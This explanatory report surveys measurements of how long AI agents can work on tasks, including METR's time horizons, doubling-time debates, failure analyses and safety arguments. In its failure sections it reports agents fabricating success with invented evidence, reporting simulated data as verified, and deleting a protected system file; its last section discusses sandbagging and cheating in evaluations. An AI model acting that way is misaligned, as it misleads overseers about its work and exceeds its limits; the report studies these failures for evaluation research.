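The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Tasks of that length were about equally hard for models on average, whatever their human time. A model therefore needed only a little more ability to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but much more to go from 30 minutes to five hours.

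To check whether the flexible curve was an improvement, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their method beat the shared-slope version of METR's method on all 12 measures of prediction quality, although for most individual models the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The gains came largely from GPT-4-era models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. Some of those models' new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so this result does little to change the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6.

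In a second version of their analysis, Nguyen and Fithian estimated a separate difficulty for each task and an ability score for each model. After rescaling, the ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the time horizons from their own curve did. METR's chart may therefore be better for ranking models by general ability on these tasks than for measuring that ability in hours.

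The same problem could return as evaluators add longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours. If tasks of 40 and 200 hours turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a model's time horizon could jump from 40 to 200 hours with little gain in ability. If difficulty instead rose sharply over some range of task lengths, real progress would look like a plateau.

Outside software, how long a task takes humans sometimes barely predicts how difficult it is for AI models. In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR excluded benchmarks from the main analysis when the relationship between human time and model success was too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful. Nguyen and Fithian cite video understanding as one such case, and they also cite later work that found a weak relationship across a broad range of tasks from ordinary jobs.

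### Why the trend is firmer than the figures

If every human time in METR's suite were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the ratios between models' horizons would be the same. The doubling time, which is how long the best models take to double their horizon, would therefore not change. Any error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

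METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about five hours to 28. Random uncertainty in the human times mattered less, widening the confidence intervals by 14%.

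Kwa and colleagues had similarly observed that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon. In their original data, the 95% interval for the doubling time was about 19% either way, far narrower than the interval for any recent model's horizon. The shape of the curve also matters little for the doubling time. One reply in the discussion of shash42's critique pointed out that many different curves produce the same exponential trend.

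Errors that grow or shrink with task length can still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger contractors took on the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and progress would look slower than it was. METR also acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite.

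A well-measured past trend may also be a poor guide to the future. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four different growth curves to METR's results, using a statistical model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The four curves fit equally well and agree about the past, but diverge sharply when extended into the future. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, a much larger error than METR found with its own alternative curves, which changed the 80% horizon by a factor of two at most. The 80% figures seem to depend more on modelling choices than the 50% figures do, so they deserve less weight.

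### Comparing models with people who also fail

METR's contractors often failed the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to these contractors and found a human 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Taken literally, this would mean that OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes in 2025, had already overtaken skilled professionals.

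Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because some failures were weak evidence of how hard the task was. Contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, so someone stuck on a hard task could often expect to earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another. Some lacked the expertise for a task, and others stopped for unclear reasons, possibly boredom or an interruption.

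The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* nevertheless argues for using the human failures. People become less reliable as tasks get longer, so a fixed 50% threshold is stricter on long tasks than on short ones. The essay proposes defining the horizon as the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than the human contractors. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% measure over the same period. The essay concludes that models would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty.

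One objection appears in the title of a response, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. That is more than 800,000 years. Such numbers can arise because the proposed horizon is the point where two curves cross. If the model has horizon *h* and slope *β*, and people have horizon *h′* and slope *β′*, the crossing point is at

log t = (β log h − β′ log h′) / (β − β′)

When the two slopes are similar, the denominator is close to zero and the result can be enormous. Suppose a model has a horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.6, while people have a horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.5. The curves cross at about 2,060 hours, roughly a working year. If the human slope were 0.55, they would cross at about 2.8 million hours. At the first crossing point, both the model and the people would succeed less than 3% of the time, so the measure depends on task lengths at which almost every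 attempt fails and for which METR has no tasks.

The essay's author accepted that these horizons are very sensitive to the human results and that METR needs better human data. But when the author assumed stronger human performance, the projected date of human-level horizons moved only from early to late 2026. The author mainly argued that a trend at a fixed success rate does not directly measure progress towards human-level performance.

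That point holds, because a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could be better or worse than a person at 12-hour tasks, depending on how often the person fails. The 1.9-month doubling time is much less reliable, because it depends on human failures that METR attributes partly to its own payment scheme. A contractor who quit after two hours to earn more elsewhere might have finished the task in six.

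## How long are the tasks that models can now complete?

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours, or a little over three working days. GPT-2, a leading model of 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. The 27-hour figure comes mostly from software tasks whose answers a program can check. Progress on other kinds of work is harder to express in hours, but where a comparison is possible, the horizons are much shorter.

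### From two seconds to twelve hours

The table gives METR's estimates for some of the models that led the field when they came out.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
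| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

On METR's tasks, GPT-2 could almost pick a script out of four files by name. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in March 2025, had about even odds of writing a data converter that takes a person 56 minutes to write. Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to complete an eight-hour task such as speeding up a trading simulation.

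The first three rows come from METR's original suite, because those models could not use the newer scaffold without major changes. The other rows come from Time Horizon 1.1. Changing suites can move a model's horizon considerably. GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. Every row except the last predates METR's March 2026 software correction, so the more recent of those horizons may be somewhat too high.

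### How quickly horizons have doubled

METR has published several doubling times, which differ in the years and the tasks they cover.

| Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, 2019 to 2025 | Original suite | 196 days (about 7 months) | 3.6-fold |
| Leading models since 2023 | Original suite | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Leading models since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 7-fold |
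| Leading models since 2024 | Original suite | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Leading models since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Public models, November 2026 update | Extended suite, largely software | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10-fold |

The seven-month figure dates from March 2025. METR recalculated it in January 2026, using the new suite for every model that could run on it, and again got 196 days.

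Starting the trend later makes growth look faster, and so does switching to the new suite. For models released since 2023, the switch shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days, although the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new estimate is just inside the old suite's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days.

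### Where the old suite stopped working

By February 2026, METR's suite was close to saturation, the point at which models pass so much of a test that it can no longer measure the differences between them. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to take a human more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

A stronger model therefore had little room to score higher. Suppose two models have the same slope of 0.6, but one has a horizon of 20 hours (two and a half working days) and the other 60 hours (seven and a half). On 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours, METR's formula predicts about 11 passes for the first model and 14 for the second. Chance or a couple of faulty tasks could easily account for that difference.

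In May 2026, METR set 16 hours as the limit for reliable measurements. That is two working days, or about where multi-day work begins. The chart could still show that a model had reached 16-hour tasks, but not how far beyond that it could go.

Forecasters had to revise their forecasts without good measurements. In January, Cotra expected the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours on the same sort of tasks and doubted that METR could build a task suite to measure a horizon that long.

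Part of the case for the higher forecast came from projects outside the suite. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, and had ported a large computer game to a new platform, each of which would have taken a person weeks or months. But these projects had extremely precise specifications. An agent writing a compiler can check its work against a standard and a large body of existing programs, and it seldom has to decide what the user wants. Cotra suggests that agents already had horizons above 100 hours on work like this, while their horizons on METR's less precisely specified tasks were much shorter.

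### The update of November 2026

The 27-hour result comes from the harder tasks with checkable answers that METR added in this update. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

The new figure is lower than a simple projection from the old ones. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best model nine months later should have reached nearly 70 hours. Harder tasks or an overestimate for Opus 4.6 could explain the shortfall. Starting from 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest of METR's alternative estimates for that model, the same projection gives about 30 hours, which is close to what METR measured. The gap is therefore poor evidence that progress slowed during 2026, but a good reason not to join the old and new figures into a single trend line.

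Some press reports give a higher figure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A standard work week is 40 hours, about 1.5 times METR's highest figure. The two figures are compatible if "can finish" means "sometimes finishes". With a slope like that of Opus 4.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 44% of 40-hour tasks and would reach 80% success only on tasks of under three hours. "About three days, half the time" summarizes METR's result better than "a work week", which suggests that a model can reliably complete a week-long assignment.

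#### Tasks that call for judgement

Models did worse on the update's open-ended tasks. METR's researchers considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models have improved somewhat at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Yet none of the designs was useful, so the bar is presumably lower than the standard a design must meet before METR would adopt it. For instance, a design could be sound enough to discuss with a colleague but need so much reworking that starting over would be quicker.

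Nobody can calculate a doubling time from a few tasks whose verdicts do not convert into hours. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year might mean that useful designs are months away, or that most of the work remains. An AI would also have to design evaluations and choose research directions well to take over AI research, so the uncertainty is about the abilities that matter most for that question.

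### Horizons on other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR used existing benchmarks to examine other domains and found similar exponential growth, although horizons at any one time differed widely between domains. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of a day in one occupation might have a horizon of minutes in another.

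Even within software, how well agents do depends heavily on how a task is set and scored. METR found that agents do worse on "messier" tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. A colleague may reject a program that passes every check, for example because it lacks documentation or breaks the conventions of the surrounding code.

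A model's horizon also shrinks when it cannot write out its reasoning. Current models normally write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon without a chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes. AISI's estimate, based only on mathematics, was 30 minutes. These horizons are short compared with those of agents that can reason at length, but they came sooner than the same researchers had predicted. Using data up to April 2026, they had expected such horizons to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

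#### Research work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most informative figures on real work. It estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human intervention, and groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two months:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
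|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models.

By METR's formula, these percentages imply a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months, if the typical task in each group lies at the geometric mean of the group's limits. The October horizon is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The comparison is loose, because the models may differ and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Real research tasks depend on a company's own code and unwritten knowledge, which METR's self-contained tasks deliberately leave out.

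The gap looks even larger in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay by the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026). Naam compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the internal horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

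This contrast is so sharp partly because it relies on projections. Naam's reconstruction of the frontier for 1 September has an *80%* horizon of 26.7 hours, while METR's own November update reported a *50%* horizon of 27 hours. Much of the discrepancy is therefore between the projection and METR's measurements, before any comparison with real work.

The other is the 80% threshold. The rough calculation from OpenAI's figures also gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October, up from 13 minutes in March. By that measure OpenAI's agents barely improved, even though their success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled. As in METR's own data, a flatter curve held down the 80% horizon. Naam's essay is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents do in real research, but weaker evidence that progress there is slow.

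Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar check by Epoch AI, which gave six models tasks that its own staff do. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores.

### Has progress sped up?

Researchers have disagreed about this since at least 2025. In August of that year, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reviewed earlier arguments for very fast progress. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and this might have produced eight-hour horizons by that summer. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. The essay estimated that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was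 only somewhat faster than before.

In its original analysis, METR favoured a single exponential, meaning growth with a constant doubling time. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. Growth in horizons has shown no sign of slowing, and without such a sign, small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

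With another year of data, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reached a different conclusion. It tested eight curves on four measures of ability: METR's time horizon, the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted each curve to the results up to a given date, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the process. This guards against favoring a curve that fits past results closely but predicts badly.

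Three of the measures, including METR's, showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Separate trends for reasoning models and for all other models predicted these three measures best. Reasoning models, which developers began to release in 2024, write out a chain of thought before answering. They brought a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On METR's measure, each trend is exponential, so the acceleration amounts to a single increase in the growth rate.

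Several curves with continuous acceleration did almost as well, and Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts, because horizons would keep doubling every few months after a single change of pace, but each doubling would take less time than the last under continuous acceleration.

The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. On WeirdML tasks, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, unlike the conditions that recent training has concentrated on. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But Epoch also warns that the three measures that did accelerate all centre on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. Progress on work that is hard to check may not have sped up as much.

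Some of the apparent acceleration could come from how the horizon is measured. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length between two and 30 minutes, and leading models crossed that range in 2024 and early 2025. On the new suite, GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. Any trend that starts in 2024 includes this period of easier gains, which probably makes the 89-day doubling time too short.

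The flat range can't explain the later growth, all of which lies above it. Task length rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in about a year, doubling every three months or slightly longer. If we use the estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes from METR's best-predicting curve instead of 12 hours, the doubling time is just under four months. Both figures are well below the old seven months, so there is a strong case that growth is faster than it was in 2019 to 2023.

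There is much less evidence that the pace is still increasing. METR's trend since 2024 already had a doubling time of 89 days in January 2026, shorter than the November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days), so the sequence of seven months, 131 days and 3.6 months doesn't show steady acceleration. AI could increase the pace further by speeding up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, believe this is already happening, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If they are right, the doubling times of public models should fall below 89 days as the systems built with that help are released.

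## Why do models fail on long tasks?

A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that it never repairs, a problem researchers call compounding error. If a task has 100 necessary steps, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time but cannot repair any error, it will complete the task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

The same arithmetic means that a small gain in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent completes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the number of steps *H* that an agent can complete with probability *s* when each step succeeds with probability *p*:

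H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 693 steps. A test of single steps would show an improvement of only 0.9 percentage points.

Fixing errors helps in the same way as making fewer of them. If the agent still makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

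### A constant failure rate

METR's tasks don't come divided into steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version based on human time. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work that the task would take a person. Its success rate is

success = 2^(−t/h)

where *t* is the task's human time and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive material, since every additional *h* hours of work halves the chance of success. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

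For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the formula gives an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours. A 48-hour task lasts four half-lives, so the agent would complete one in 16 such tasks, or about 6%. With a slope of 0.6, which is close to that of Opus 4.6, METR's logistic curve gives 30% for the same task and horizon.

The gap between the two curves matters because METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so predictions about longer tasks depend on which curve is assumed. Under Ord's formula, doubling the agent's horizon from 12 to 24 hours would raise its success rate on 48-hour tasks to only 25%, which is still lower than the logistic curve predicts for the 12-hour agent.

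Ord drew the constant-rate curve over METR's results for six models and judged by eye that it fitted about as well overall as METR's curve, while using one adjustable number per model instead of two. Ord called for a formal test.

### A failure rate that falls

METR's human contractors did not fit Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. The formula therefore predicts that they would succeed on less than 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than models at correcting earlier mistakes. Averaging the results of people with different abilities could also produce this pattern.

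Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with the Weibull model, a standard way to study when machines break down or patients die. It adds one number, *k*, to Ord's formula:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1, falls as the work goes on when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports Hamilton's finding that *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. Most values were around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Ord therefore dropped the constant-rate hypothesis.

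The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

| Human time of task | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 84% | 74% | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% | 30% |
| 120 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The data are evidence against a constant failure rate but barely distinguish the logistic curve from the Weibull. Hamilton found that the logistic fitted slightly better. In METR's test on left-out task families, the Weibull predicted about as well as most versions of the logistic. Some of the difference in the table comes from Opus 4.6's unusually flat slope. With METR's average slope of 0.87, the logistic prediction for 48 hours drops to 23%, close to the Weibull's 20%. A success rate in the twenties is better supported than the constant rate's 6%, but it is still an extrapolation.

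A falling failure rate need not mean that agents become more reliable as they work. Hamilton estimated the rate by comparing short tasks with long ones, not by observing when each run went wrong. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easier and harder tasks would produce the same pattern. If an agent had a half-life of four hours on half its tasks and 40 hours on the rest, its overall 50% horizon would be about ten hours, and it would complete 25% of 40-hour tasks. A constant failure rate with a ten-hour half-life would predict about 6%. GPT-5 passed some tasks on every attempt and failed others on every attempt, so a mixture like this probably explains at least part of the fall.

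### Where runs go wrong

On HORIZON, the benchmark that lengthens tasks by adding actions, success was stable or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply as tasks got longer. Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs on over 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms, and compared GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet at each length. The drop came almost immediately on website tasks and at greater lengths on operating system and database tasks. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, then 26%, then 7%, and Claude's fell from 96% to 4%.

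Independent errors alone would not cause such a steep fall, since an agent with a 93% chance of completing each subtask would still have a 48% chance of completing ten. One likely reason is that the robot agent had to write its whole plan before the simulator executed it, so the agent could not notice a dropped cube and pick it up again. Both models are also well behind current ones, so the task lengths at which their performance collapsed are weak evidence about today's agents.

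In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems and identify the earliest error that led to each failure. In the main data set, this error typically came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible only after a further 67% of the run.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those the agents did nothing about it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

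No one checked these labels directly, although 59% of them fell within one step of the decisive mistake that human labellers had identified separately. The study also covers only failures, so it leaves out errors that agents fixed in time. Some failures originated outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter cut off the agent in charge, and in 25 of these the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

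For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues ran or collected 1,184 failed runs and 610 successful ones, using seven models in three scaffolds on 89 command-line tasks. Claude drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every failed run. The typical failed run had 27 steps, and the error that decided its outcome came at step 7. The agent made no successful correction after about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble came only around step 16.

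The early timing of these failures fits a failure rate that falls as work goes on, and this evidence comes from the runs themselves rather than from comparing different tasks. Failing early also wastes work, because only 18% of the failed agents stopped soon after they could no longer recover. The rest went on to fix the wrong problem, repeat the same approach, run checks that could no longer help, or claim success.

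### What kinds of errors decide the outcome?

The most common cause of decisive errors in Zhao and colleagues' data was a false premise, where the agent acted on an assumption it had not checked. This accounted for 31% of decisive errors. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It built the entire site in the wrong folder before a command at step 23 showed that there was no repository there.

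Another 15% of decisive errors came from ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement. A lack of knowledge accounted for only 24%. So in most failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed or could easily have obtained it. These runs date from May 2025 onwards and involve models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the proportions may differ for newer models.

HORIZON gives examples of different kinds of forgetting. One agent was told not to modify sensitive system files and later ran a script that deleted one. The instruction was still in the model's context, the text it reads before each action, so a larger context would not have prevented the mistake. In another run, on a shopping site, the agent found that a cancelled order had cost $365.42, moved to a different page, and then went back to look for the total because it had lost track of the result.

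Agents also claim to have finished when they haven't. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success, such as a claim backed by invented evidence, in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no return, so it was usually a response to failure rather than its cause. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the last step looked correct in 84% of failed coding and terminal runs, so someone who checks only the end of a long run could easily mistake a failure for a success.

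### How often do agents recover?

Agents recover from a first mistake less than a third of the time. Rahman and colleagues analysed 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal work and biology, and found that agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs where they made a mistake. Zhao and colleagues found at least one repaired error in 71% of successful runs, or about 433 runs. If each of the 1,184 failed runs also contained an error, agents recovered in about 27% of the runs with errors, which is a similar rate.

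Recovering from only some errors seems to help little. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18% where they recovered from only some, and 21% where they recovered from none. Agents may both recover and succeed more often on easier tasks, so these figures don't show how much recovery itself helped.

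Mistakes also cluster. In Rahman and colleagues' software engineering runs, the chance of a wrong step was 3% after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. In terminal work, it rose from 5% to 58%. The 37% figure assumes that errors are independent, and these were not. An agent that stays on course can do much better than simple compounding would suggest, while one that has gone wrong tends to keep making errors.

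Sinha and colleagues tested one possible cause in an experiment that removed the need for planning and outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn, but the accuracy of even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. The more errors these contained, the more the model made in later turns. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the earlier answers were all correct, so length alone caused some of the decline.

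Whether agents recover from a mistake depends heavily on whether the environment exposes it. In Rahman and colleagues' data, software engineering agents failed to notice their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages revealed the problem. Terminal agents usually noticed a mistake but recovered only 19% of the time, because they had no comparable way to confirm a fix. This helps explain why agents have completed some very long projects with precise specifications, such as the C compiler Cotra cites, but failed at much shorter tasks that offer less feedback.

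### What has lengthened horizons?

The clearest experimental evidence is that models can complete more steps when they reason before acting. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four additions in one turn without writing out its reasoning. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, did more than 100, and GPT-5 did over 2,100. Reasoning models were also unaffected by earlier errors in their record. The task is much simpler than a real project, but the comparison between V3 and R1 comes close to isolating the effect of training a model to reason. The result also fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models have improved faster than others.

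Training on long tasks probably matters too, but its contribution is harder to measure. A single reward at the end of a 500-step attempt does not show which steps deserve credit. *The Horizon Gap* describes a shift towards rewards for individual steps, which give the model more to learn from. Developers seldom publish direct comparisons between two versions of a model that differ only in long-task training, so the main evidence that it helps is that horizons grew while developers were expanding it.

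Success depends partly on the scaffold. Across the seven models Zhao and colleagues tested, the average success rate was 30% in the weakest scaffold and 38% in the strongest. By METR's formula with its average slope, that difference is equivalent to a horizon about 1.5 times as long, or roughly two months of progress at the recent pace. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved much more, from 19% to 40%. But the scaffolds differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better memory.

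There is less evidence about memory and context management on their own. Sinha and colleagues' experiment suggests that removing old errors from the record should help models that don't reason first. Summaries can keep a long task within the model's context, but they may drop a detail that matters later. *The Horizon Gap* lists separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's among the field's main unsolved measurement problems. Larger token budgets make this separation harder because they give an agent more room to retry.

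Models check their own work best when they can draw on something outside their own reasoning. *The Horizon Gap* concludes that they do not reliably correct their reasoning without such help, and Rahman and colleagues found that agents caught a mistake with no visible symptom in only about one run in seven. Having a separate model watch the run isn't an easy solution either. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs and flag those past the point of no return. Its flags were correct 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of such runs, and rarely in advance.

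Checking finished runs has been more successful. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to find mistakes, then used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on the software benchmark SWE-bench and from 50.1% to 53.2% on the biology benchmark BixBench. The method needs several complete attempts at every task, so it suits work where the user can discard failed attempts, but it cannot undo actions such as deleting a database or sending a message.

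## Why is completing multi-day tasks treated as a warning sign?

A model that loses track of a project after a few hours is unlikely, on its own, to cause a harm that would take a skilled person weeks of connected work. Evaluators have therefore used short time horizons as evidence of safety. In November 2025, METR considered a 50% horizon below 20 hours too short for the two routes to catastrophe it examined. A year later, public models had reached 27 hours. Passing that threshold removes a reason for confidence but doesn't show that the models are dangerous, because a harmful project also requires the right skills, access to its target and weak enough safeguards.

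### The argument and its weak points

The argument has three steps:

1. Some serious harms require a long chain of dependent work.
2. A model that cannot sustain such work cannot cause those harms alone.
3. A time horizon far below the length of the work is therefore evidence of safety, and that evidence disappears as horizons grow.

The first step holds for only some harms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets capability thresholds, or levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. A model would cross one if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and the other if it could substitute for scarce experts on a well-funded team. In either case, people could do the months of work themselves and ask the model only about the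 parts they didn't understand. A chatbot with no tools and a horizon of minutes could cross these thresholds if its answers were good enough, so a short horizon is almost no evidence that a model is below them.

The second step holds only if the agent works alone. A person who looks in on an agent every hour can catch the unchecked assumptions that ruin long runs, and together they may finish a project that the agent could not. The step also requires the horizon to be an upper limit, but models sometimes complete much longer tasks. Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person a working month, or 160 hours. At METR's average slope, a model with a 20-hour horizon would complete it about 14% of the time, although this estimate extends the curve far beyond METR's longest tasks.

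The third step assumes that a low score reflects low ability. A model could also score poorly because some tasks are broken or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. METR looked for both problems in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR's researchers examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging, though they described their evidence as weak. They also removed seven faulty tasks and counted successful cheating as success, which raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 5 hours 15 minutes, still well short of multi-day work.

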